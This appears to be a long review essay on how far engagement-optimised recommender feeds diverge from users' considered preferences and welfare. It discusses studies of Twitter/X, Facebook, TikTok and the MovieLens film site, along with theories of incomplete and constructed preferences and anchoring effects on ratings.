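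Users can still choose on impulse when autoplay is off and they pick from a menu of videos, because a thumbnail can appeal to impulse too. If each thumbnail has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A longer menu gives users better options for a deliberate choice but makes them less likely to choose deliberately. A platform that sets the menu's length by engagement will tend to make it too long, although Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where the best menu for the user is longer than the most engaging one.

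The number of people who visit is perhaps the most useful signal, because the considered self decides whether to open the app. Suppose that users differ in *W* in the earlier example of two feeds with 14-item sessions. A user gets positive utility from the moreish feed only if *W* is below 15/14, or about 1.07, but from the other feed if *W* is below 3. The moreish feed would therefore attract only people with little else to do, while the other would attract almost everyone.

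### How realistic is the model?

Most of these results assume that the user correctly estimates her expected utility from a visit, though she need not know *p*, *q* and *v* separately. If her estimate is correct, the platform can waste the whole benefit of its content but can never leave her worse off than if it didn't exist, because she would stop coming. But her estimate may well be wrong. Suppose *p* is really 0.95, so that a visit is worth 10 − 19 = −9, but she believes that *p* is 0.8 and expects a utility of 6. She will keep visiting and losing 9 each time, at least until she learns from experience. The platform could then no longer tell from the number of visits that anything was wrong.

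Kleinberg and colleagues mention another way that watching can bypass the considered self. When a friend posts a video on another site, a user can start watching without deciding to visit the platform it came from.

In the model, items are also independent of one another and their quality doesn't change during a session. A real recommender puts its best guesses first, and someone who clicks on one gossip video will probably be offered another. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a session uses up only a tiny part of a platform's stock, so the mix of content shouldn't change much before the user leaves. This is plausible for the decline in quality down a ranking but less so for runs of similar videos. They also tried a version in which the user's interest fades steadily instead of ending at a random moment, and her behaviour was much the same. They leave out habit, although they cite evidence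 that it may play a large part in overuse. The model also leaves out users who plan ahead to steer the algorithm, for instance by not clicking on things they don't want to see more of.

Dividing a person into two selves is another kind of simplification. Psychologists have long contrasted fast, automatic responses with slow, deliberate ones, and many have supposed that the brain computes them by different methods. In one recent version, deliberate evaluation uses a model of the world, which is accurate but demanding, while automatic evaluation uses a less demanding method that makes more errors. Melnikoff (2025) challenges this with evidence that the more accurate method also shapes automatic evaluations. That finding is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which only requires that people sometimes continue without considering whether to stop. They say they borrow the names "system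 1" and "system 2" without relying on the usual psychology behind them. But if automatic responses can be well informed, a platform has less reason to discount a reaction merely because it was quick.

In the model, nothing the user enjoys after her considered self has had enough counts toward her utility. If each of the nine unwanted items in the example gave her a pleasure worth 0.5, and that counted, her utility would be 5.5 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth 1, the extra viewing would do her no harm. Whether the considered self should decide what counts is a question about what is good for a person, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it should.

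The paper does not estimate *p*, *q* or *v* for any real platform. Its model shows that longer sessions could conceal falling utility, but not how often this happens.

### Choices made in a hurry

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea with data in *Automating Automaticity*. They reasoned that people act on prejudice more when they choose quickly, so an algorithm trained on quick choices should be more biased than one trained on slow choices. In their model, an item's value has less influence on whether a user clicks if the item is from her out-group rather than her own group, and this difference is larger when she is in a hurry. The algorithm learns only from clicks, so it ranks out-group items lower than the user would on reflection.

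In Agan and colleagues' first experiment, 981 Americans each chose 4 films from a list of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a particular race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so they had no connection with how good the films were. The experiment also varied time pressure. Participants in the rushed condition had 5 minutes, were told this was not much time, and saw a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a clock that counted in minutes.

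Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with a base rate of 17.8% for out-group recommendations. Among unrushed participants, the difference was 1.4 points, and the evidence that it was above zero was weak. The pattern did not appear in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the own-group preference was 0.5 points in the rushed condition and 0.8 in the unrushed condition. Neither figure was statistically significant.

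Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed choices, and tested both on the same held-out participants. The table shows how many places higher each algorithm ranked films recommended by someone from the participant's own group.

| Training data | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rushed choices | 2.7 places | 3.3 places |
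| Unrushed choices | about 1 place | 1.9 places |

Oddly, the algorithms in the second experiment showed a clear bias that people's own choices did not. Agan and colleagues explain that people's choices depend on many things missing from an algorithm's data, so its predictions can't reflect them. The data it does have, including the recommender's race and gender, therefore account for more of the variation in its scores than in people's choices. If two films differ in the data only by the recommender's name, even a tiny difference in predicted clicks always ranks the same one higher.

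This explanation is sound, but it applies equally to chance differences. An algorithm trained on a sample in which own-group films happened to do slightly better would consistently rank those films higher. So the second experiment is only weak evidence that haste caused the bias.

A larger repeat may resolve this question. Agan (2025), a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, describes two runs with 1,600 white men each. The rushed group has a 5-minute limit in one run and a 1-minute limit in the other. According to the registration, the design could reliably detect a difference between rushed and unrushed participants of 2.1 percentage points or more. The first experiment found a difference of 1.7 points, with fewer participants. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

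Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms, one that ranks friends' posts in the News Feed and one that ranks suggested friends under "People You May Know". In a survey of 300 people, respondents reported deciding more carefully whom to add as a friend than which posts to respond to. If haste produces bias, the bias should be stronger in the News Feed.

In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens while an interviewer recorded the race of each person whose post appeared among the first 60 items. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. Among posts that users wanted equally, the News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The interviewers did the same with friend suggestions for 436 of these users and detected no bias. This result was precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about 0.19 places.

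An audit of 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, found a similar result. The News Feed ranked posts from a user's own group 1.11 places higher than posts from the other group. The difference for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but this estimate was much less precise.

Users rated posts from their own group and the other group about the same, and none of the 50 participants whom the researchers asked had guessed that the study was about race. For 104 of the American users, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of the ten they had last interacted with. The feed's share fell between the other two, as one would expect if Facebook learned from users' behaviour.

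These audits are good evidence that the News Feed favoured people's own groups more than their stated wishes would justify, but weaker evidence that automatic behaviour was the reason. The two algorithms do different jobs, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that comparing them does not isolate the effect of automatic behaviour as cleanly as the laboratory work does. They also asked users different questions about the two lists. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was, which is not the same as wanting that person as a friend.

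Still, the studies suggest that people put more thought into some kinds of engagement than others, a difference that the model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves out and that a platform could measure. When Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites, people reported thinking much more about some actions than others, even within a single platform. X's formula adds up predictions for actions as different as pausing on a post and following its author. If people pause without thinking but follow after some thought, they may not want content that makes them pause but never follow. Agan and colleagues propose using such differences to estimate how far behaviour departs from preference.

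### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) includes quick reactions in a broader account of what she calls functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises and the human goals its predictions are supposed to serve. This mismatch occurs even though the system works as its designers intended.

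Lerman proposes three mechanisms. The first is that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered judgements. This makes them easier to predict, so a system that optimises for predicted behaviour comes to favour them. Second, these reactions become training data for the next round of recommendations, which lets small early differences grow. Third, across millions of users, these loops can produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between political groups.

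Her best evidence for feedback loops comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few became far more popular than the rest, and these songs differed between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured among people who could not see its popularity, predicted its success poorly. But MusicLab's ranking was the same for everyone and did not depend on impulse, so the experiment supports only one of the three mechanisms.

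Lerman applies the framework to problems as different as polarisation and eating disorders, but she reports no new experiment. In both cases she argues that platforms amplify whatever provokes a predictable emotional response, such as anger at opponents or envy of other people's bodies. She acknowledges that researchers still disagree about whether social media causes mental illness. Because her account explains so many different harms by the same process, it needs evidence for that process in each case, and so far much of the evidence is indirect.

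Platforms often respond to complaints by collecting more behavioural data or building better predictive models. Lerman's most useful argument is that more data about quick reactions cannot close the gap between engagement and welfare, and that a more accurate model may widen it by provoking people more effectively. She also doubts that openness would solve the problem, because people who know how a feed works on them still respond to it.

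Her argument does not rule out every use of behavioural data, though. If users correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them, records of who comes back and who leaves at a break would distinguish the feed worth 1 from the feed worth 28 without a survey.

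## How far apart are what users engage with and what they say they want?

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues leaves open how far engagement and user value diverge on real platforms. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They mixed the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for each user with posts from a simpler feed, then asked the user which ones they wanted to see (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

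### Twitter users rate their own feeds

Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while copying the first ten tweets of their personalised feed. The researchers also collected the first ten tweets of each person's chronological feed, which shows recent posts from followed accounts, newest first. A survey then presented both sets in random order. For each tweet, participants reported how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, which the researchers scored as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. Some people took part up to four times, for a total of 1,730 surveys.

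| Average | Chronological feed | Algorithm's feed | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to see it, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see it, political tweets | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | +0.47 |
| Share of tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | +0.27 |
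| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.941 | 1.030 | +0.12 |

The last column divides each difference by a standard deviation (SD), which measures how much participants' averages varied in the chronological feed. Averages over ten tweets vary less than single tweets do, so an effect can look moderate in this column and still be hard to notice while scrolling. For example, the rise in hostile tweets is about one extra in every 32 tweets.

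Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across all tweets, a difference equivalent to one tweet in 50 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". Among political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones, by the equivalent of about one tweet in 18.

The algorithm came out slightly ahead in the ratings overall, so the overall result doesn't support critics of engagement ranking. But the lead is small for a system that can choose from far more tweets than the newest ten. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so it had a clear advantage in engagement but almost none in ratings.

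The algorithm's feed made readers feel more of all four emotions. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because platforms keep the changes that bring people back. Anger dominated in political tweets, and the political tweets the algorithm chose left people thinking worse of the other side. Users may have rated these tweets lower partly because Twitter's algorithm also recommended tweets from accounts they did not follow, and people may care less for political remarks by strangers.

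### A feed built from the answers

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they kept the ten highest-rated of the roughly 20 tweets in the survey, breaking ties at random. Selecting tweets this way ensures high ratings, so the simulation is mainly useful for showing what else changes. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content.

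Almost all of the drop in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, and almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Participants' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the algorithm's.

In the Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues, people's stated wishes favoured their own racial or religious group less than the News Feed did. But Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case time to reflect would not weaken the preference.

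The result also depended on how the researchers broke ties. An average rating of about 0.5 means that at least half of the tweets received a yes, so a typical participant had around ten or more tweets tied for first place. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the simulated feed contained far less hostility and no longer showed people more of their own side. Both versions matched the ratings equally well, because a yes to two tweets doesn't show which one the user would rather see.

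The pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had supplied about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. The participants were also unusual. About 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey.

Ratings from a single sitting miss slower effects too. Over months, an algorithm influences which accounts people follow and what authors write, so it had probably already changed the chronological feeds in the audit. The audit therefore probably understates how much the algorithm changes what people see. The algorithm may also change the raters themselves. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X in which moving people onto the algorithmic feed shifted their political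 opinions, while moving others off it had no comparable effect. The audit can't be used to determine whether users would like the long-run result more or less than the tweets they rated.

### Stated values and amplified posts

Epstein and colleagues compared feeds with people's general values rather than their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, such as caring, tradition and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

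To measure amplification, the researchers examined which posts from followed accounts the algorithm promoted into "For You". They left out strangers' posts, so those cannot explain the result. A regression gave each value a positive coefficient if posts expressing it were more likely to be promoted and a negative one if they were less likely. The researchers then compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by coefficient and one by how important each user said the values were. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

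The average correlation was −0.150. The values in posts from accounts that users followed correlated with the users' own values at 0.302, so people had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. The ranking then worked against that choice. The table gives the correlations by party.

| What the researchers compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
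| Values the algorithm amplified, in a repeat of the study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought it amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

These correlations are modest. A correlation of −0.15 means roughly that the algorithm and the user rank any two of the 19 values in the same order about 45% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 42% for Democrats and about 60% for the accounts people follow.

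The coefficients appear to describe the feed as a whole, with one per value rather than one per user. If so, the study shows that the feed generally tilts against participants' stated values, and shows less about how well it adapts to any one person. The algorithm promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and nature. In most countries people rank caring for others near the top of their values, so demoting it would produce a negative correlation for almost anyone, even if they only say that caring matters most to them.

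The lower half of the table suggests that some kinds of engagement match stated values better than others. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values about as well as the accounts they followed did. Replies were the exception, and their correlation with stated values was negative only among Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users reply to posts they object to, and that X, which gave replies far more weight than likes, then shows them more such posts as a result. Democrats might be more exposed to this loop because posts expressing Republican values attract most of the engagement on X.

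This explanation rests on very few replies. The researchers had value labels for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65 replies, divided between two parties. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. Their study also did not compare more and less accurate algorithms, so it does not support the statement in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that the feed drifts further from what users care about as it gets better at reading their behaviour.

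Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the loop in a post responding to the study, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, and that X had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. According to Bier, giving a large boost to predicted replies on friends' posts cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is a company's account of its own fix, but Bier had little reason to invent the problem.

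### Are the answers only aspirations?

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A user who tells a researcher that she wants accurate news, and then likes a post about a conspiracy, may have wanted to impress the researcher. Or she may sincerely want to read better news and fail to do it. Her answer is the same in both cases, but a platform that acted on it would bore her in the first and serve her well in the second.

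This bias could have affected the Twitter audit. The question about wanting to see more such tweets comes last in the list of survey questions, after those about the tweet author's anger and hostility. Someone who has just labelled a tweet as hostile may hesitate to ask for more like it. But the feed built from participants' answers contained about as many attacks on their political opponents as the algorithm's feed did, and people trying hard to look good would probably have rejected those.

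In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to limit the bias when studying Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Half of the posts came from low-quality sources, such as untrustworthy news sites and conspiracy pages, but were not labelled as such. Participants gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

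In a follow-up interview, twenty participants used 15 posts to arrange a feed for an imaginary person, such as a 24-year-old liberal activist or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking of the same posts less than random orderings did. Participants put reliable sources near the top, and one placed Fox News and CNN side by side so the reader would see more than one kind of content. On average, the feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas ranking by the Twitter users' ratings had reduced the number of tweets from the other side.

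Choosing for someone else removes the temptation to flatter oneself, but it may also encourage people to prescribe a feed that they would find dull. Kim and colleagues accept that the imaginary readers may have distanced participants from how they would judge their own feeds. The two survey tasks also differ partly because one decision was rushed and the other was careful. That fits the theory that haste causes the gap, but giving people a minute and a visible timer may rush them more than ordinary scrolling does.

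The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers kept only people who had one, meaning they engaged with low-quality content in the mock feed but then gave that category one coin or none. Of the 38 people who reached this test, 34 showed a gap, but the test may have been easy to pass. If it applied to each type of post separately, someone who spread her ten coins evenly over eight posts would have given most of them one coin, and any reaction to a low-quality post could then have counted as a gap.

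Four of the 20 interviewees built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking as a company would. The other two said they wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, so the posts they chose did not reflect that preference. A platform that asked them to rate posts one at a time would have misjudged what they valued.

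### When people pay to use less

Economists have also studied the gap through choices with real consequences. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) paid some participants to use social media less for a while and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time.

The limits are better evidence of conflict within a person than the payments are. A limit can't help someone who always does what she thinks best, because it can only stop her from doing so. Yet participants who could set limits used social media substantially less. The payments reduced use even after they had ended, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

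From these responses and a model of habit and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. For someone who spends an hour a day on social media, that would be about 19 minutes. The estimate depends on the model, since nobody can observe how much the same people would have used social media with perfect self-control. It also covers only the amount of use, not the content, so it doesn't show that a different ranking would eliminate the unwanted use.

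Social desirability is a weak explanation for these results, because participants changed their behavior, not just their answers. The experiment also casts doubt on an assumption in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, that users correctly judge what a visit will be worth to them. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems and inattentive to how habits form, which makes visitor numbers a less reliable signal than the model suggests.

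### Platforms that users would rather do without

People may also use a platform they dislike because everyone else is on it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in 2023. They asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers might later make a random offer and would pay it only if it met the student's price. A false price could therefore only make students miss an offer they wanted or commit them to one they didn't.

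The researchers asked the question in three ways. In the first, other students kept their accounts. In the second, the researchers had also asked the other participating students at the same university to deactivate their accounts in exchange for money. In the third, all participating students would deactivate together, and each student could either demand payment for this or give up money to make it happen. The table shows how much current users valued four weeks of access, on average.

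| What happens to other students' accounts | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| They stay active | $55 | $47 |
| Researchers offer to pay for deactivation | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone deactivates together | −$24 | −$6 |

A negative value means that a user would pay to have the platform gone for everyone, including themselves. The value was negative for 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users.

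The first and third rows are consistent if staying off a popular platform is unpleasant. If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, then using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one without it must be worth $55 less, or −$79. The average user is therefore better off using TikTok while others do, but would be best off if nobody did. For Instagram, the corresponding values are −$6 and −$53.

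This can happen without any failure of self-control, so it differs from the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe. In their model, a user who correctly judges a visit and decides to make it must be better off than if the platform did not exist. The students could open TikTok with full self-control and still be worse off, because other people's use of it had made staying off it worse. A better ranking might make the time on TikTok more pleasant, but it would not by itself remove the harm of being left out.

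Doubt that a joint deactivation would happen probably does not explain the result. The deactivation required two-thirds of the students at their university to sign up, and on average the students put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. But those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform. A general dislike of phones probably does not explain the result either, because the same procedure gave a large positive value for map apps. However, the students may differ from older users and from children, and campus life probably makes being left out worse than it would be elsewhere.

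Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, also report survey answers on whether users would prefer to live in a world without each app. For Instagram, 57% of users said they would, somewhat more than the 46% who put a negative value on it in the experiment. For TikTok, only 33% said they would, compared with 60% in the experiment. A four-week break that everyone takes together may appeal to people who would not want to abolish the app. About a quarter of TikTok users seem to have been willing to give up money for the break without wanting TikTok to disappear, so estimates of how many people are trapped depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

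## What if the user has no complete or settled preference?

A user may have no definite preference between many pairs of items in a feed. The arguments so far have mostly relied on her having one, even if she acts against it or the platform misreads it. Some of the users who would give up money for a joint break from TikTok, but would not abolish it, may likewise have had no settled view of the app until a researcher asked for one.

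Suppose a platform offers someone the same two videos on twenty evenings, and she picks each ten times. She may be indifferent, meaning the two are equally good to her. Her preferences may be incomplete, in which case she ranks neither video above the other but doesn't consider them equal. Or her preferences may be unstable, so that she prefers one video on some evenings and the other on the rest. The click log looks the same in all three cases, but the platform should respond differently. It can show an indifferent user whichever video is cheaper to stream. A user who can't rank the videos may want to see both and decide for herself. A user with unstable preferences benefits if the platform can work out which video she prefers tonight.

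### Completeness and transitivity

Economists usually assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, also likes *x* at least as much as *z*. Together, these assumptions put a person's options in a single order, possibly with ties, so an economist can represent that order by giving each option a number, as a recommender does when it scores items.

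Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory without the assumption that people can compare any two options. He thought this assumption, called completeness, was perhaps the most questionable axiom of the standard theory, because it describes people badly and he saw no good reason why a rational person must satisfy it. In his version, a preferred option still gets a higher number, but options a person can't compare may also get different numbers.

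Preferences can be incomplete for several reasons, according to *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023). A person may be undecided, or the members of a group, such as a family sharing a streaming account, may disagree. An observer may also have seen too few choices to know someone's full ranking. More data would solve only the last of these problems.

### The small-improvement test

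Philosophers distinguish incompleteness from indifference by making one option slightly worse and checking whether the person then prefers the other. Suppose three videos are scored from 0 to 10 on enjoyment and informativeness. A is a comedy sketch (8, 3), B is a documentary about housing (3, 8), and A-minus is the same sketch with worse sound (7, 3). A user ranks one video above another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one. She prefers A to A-minus, but she can't rank B against either version of the sketch, because B is less enjoyable and more informative than both.

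If the user were indifferent between A and B, any small improvement to one would make her prefer it. She prefers A to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A, so by transitivity she would also prefer B to A-minus. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent between A and B.

No single score can reproduce these judgements. A must score higher than A-minus, so B's score can't equal both. The system must therefore rank B above or below at least one of them, which is a judgement the user never made. For example, if B has the same score as A, it ranks above A-minus.

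The user's rule is extreme, because she would refuse to rank a video scoring (10, 3) against one scoring (0, 4), and few people would hesitate over that. Real users probably accept some trade-offs between enjoyment and information and reject others, with a range in between where they have no view. A user may also have a complete ranking that she hasn't worked out yet. More thought would then help her, but the platform would still be guessing in the meantime.

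### Can choices reveal indecision?

Incomplete preferences make it harder to infer what people prefer from their behaviour. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences fairly directly if preferences are complete. But someone who can't rank two options will still pick one if she has to, and her choice doesn't reveal a preference.

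One option is to treat all inconsistent choices as indifference, so that anyone who chose A one day and B the next would count as indifferent between them. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that this "would probably make indifference all-pervasive".

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that an observer who sees enough choices may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness. Someone who is indifferent between two items should treat them alike when choosing between either of them and a third. The user in the example always picks A over A-minus but doesn't always pick B over A-minus, so she isn't indifferent between A and B. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies this method to people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next.

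The table shows how often three imaginary users would pick the first video in each pair. The undecided user picks at random when she can't rank a pair, one of the possibilities that *Indecision Modeling* (2020) considers. The unstable user adds up the enjoyment and informativeness scores, using weights that change each evening. Her weight on enjoyment is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and her weight on informativeness is 1 minus that.

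| User | A or B | A or A-minus | A-minus or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Incomplete preferences | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Unstable preferences | 50% | 100% | 44% |

An experimenter who offered all three pairs could identify the indifferent user after a few evenings. Telling the other two users apart would take roughly 600 choices between A-minus and B, and their tastes would surely change before then. An ordinary feed doesn't run this experiment and rarely offers anyone the same pair twice.

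*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rationally they pursue it. An observer has to add assumptions about what counts as rational. With undecided and unstable users, for example, the observer must decide whether choices vary because the user is picking at random or because their preferences have really changed.

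Experiments suggest that people often have no strict preference between options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 138 people 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards worth £20, and let them select as many pairs as they liked. At the end, he drew one menu at random for each person. Those who had selected every pair on it received one by lottery. Those who had selected only some pairs could choose one of those, but lost part of a cash payment if they took an unselected pair instead. This gave participants a reason to select exactly the pairs they would be happiest with.

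When the menu had only two pairs, participants selected both 16% of the time. Gerasimou judged that 100 of the 138 participants came close to maximising a consistent ranking, and 83% of those had at least one tie in their ranking. His standard for "close" was fairly lenient, allowing up to 15 of a person's 50 choices to conflict with the ranking. Some of the ties may also be indecision, because a person who can't compare two pairs might select both without deciding between them.

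Letting people put off a choice gives better evidence about their preferences. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some participants did not have to choose, and many of them departed from standard rational choice only by sometimes deferring. For most of these people, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted better than the standard one. In that model, a person chooses when one option is better than all the others and defers when none is. Someone who scrolls past both the sketch and the documentary may also be deferring, but a recommender is likely to count this as a lack of interest in both.

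### Preferences that people construct when asked

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on the form of the question. When offered two bets, many people chose the one with a good chance of a small prize over the one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. A common explanation is that people construct a preference as they answer, and that naming a price draws their attention to the size of the prize.

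This might explain part of the gap that Netflix found between ratings and viewing. Members might think about a film's quality when they rate it, but about their mood when they choose something to watch late in the evening. If so, a member who gives a documentary five stars but chooses a silly film is using different criteria for each decision, and her choice need not be a failure of self-control.

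*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on how people value familiar products and simple experiences. In the best known, described in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand*, 55 business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers. They said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, including a bottle of wine, and then how much they would actually pay. According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same researchers, students with numbers in the lowest fifth priced the wine at $8.64 on average and those in the highest fifth at $27.91, although the digits had nothing to do with wine.

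A fifth of 55 students is only 11 people, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, and other economists have tended to find weaker effects when repeating experiments of this kind. More important for recommenders, once people had set a first price, their later prices rose sensibly with the quality and quantity of the goods. Ariely and colleagues conclude that such answers can create an illusion of stable underlying preferences. A model trained on them could predict new answers well, but its accuracy would not show that the person had any preference before the first question.

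The other options on display can also influence a choice. In an overview of decision biases in recommender systems, Felfernig argues that users mostly construct their preferences while using the system rather than knowing them beforehand. His first example is the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. A user torn between the sketch (A) and the documentary (B) may lean towards the sketch once she sees a worse version of it (A-minus), because the sketch is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. The platform would then record a preference for comedy, even though she has learned nothing new about the sketch or the documentary.

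### Ratings that change on a second asking

People's opinions are somewhat unstable, even about things they have already seen. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) asked users to rate items they had rated before and used the second ratings to remove noise from the data, which made recommendations significantly more accurate. Asking everyone to rate everything twice is impractical, so they also measured the gains from repeating only some of the ratings.

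Suppose each rating equals the user's settled opinion plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 stars (an invented figure). A model that knew every opinion exactly would still miss single ratings by about 0.6 stars. A platform that tried to reduce this error further by improving its model would only be fitting the noise. Averaging two independent ratings of the same item would cut the noise to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42 stars.

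Noise of this kind is the easiest form of instability to handle, because it has no direction. A rating displayed by the platform, by contrast, pulls users' answers towards it. Cosley and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Is seeing believing?*, using MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Users were quite consistent when they re-rated a film without seeing a prediction, so their opinions were far from arbitrary. But when the site displayed a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, they tended to move towards it. Some changed from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse (innovations-report, *Good ratings gone bad*).

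Those users were remembering films they had seen some time before. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings also influence people who have only just watched something (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, 2011). In their first study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom, and most saw a made-up recommender prediction that they would give it 4.5 or 1.5 stars out of 5. In the second, 197 people watched a programme that a real recommender had picked for them, and some saw a predicted rating that had been raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. In the third, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions altered by up to 1.5 stars in either direction.

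The first three rows of the table give average ratings. The last two give the average gap between the user's rating and the system's real prediction. The final column shows the difference between the high and low conditions divided by three, because the displayed ratings were three stars apart.

| Condition | High rating displayed | Low rating displayed | Pull per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
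| Sitcom, rating shown before viewing | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, rating shown after viewing | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
| Sitcom, rating shown before viewing and described as tentative | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| Personalised programme | +0.40 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | +0.53 | −0.53 | 0.35 |

The 29 people who saw no rating gave the sitcom 3.22 on average. Seeing a number moved people's ratings toward it about as much after the episode as before, even though by then it could no longer affect how much they had enjoyed watching. This suggests that the number influenced how people turned their experience into a rating more than it influenced the experience itself.

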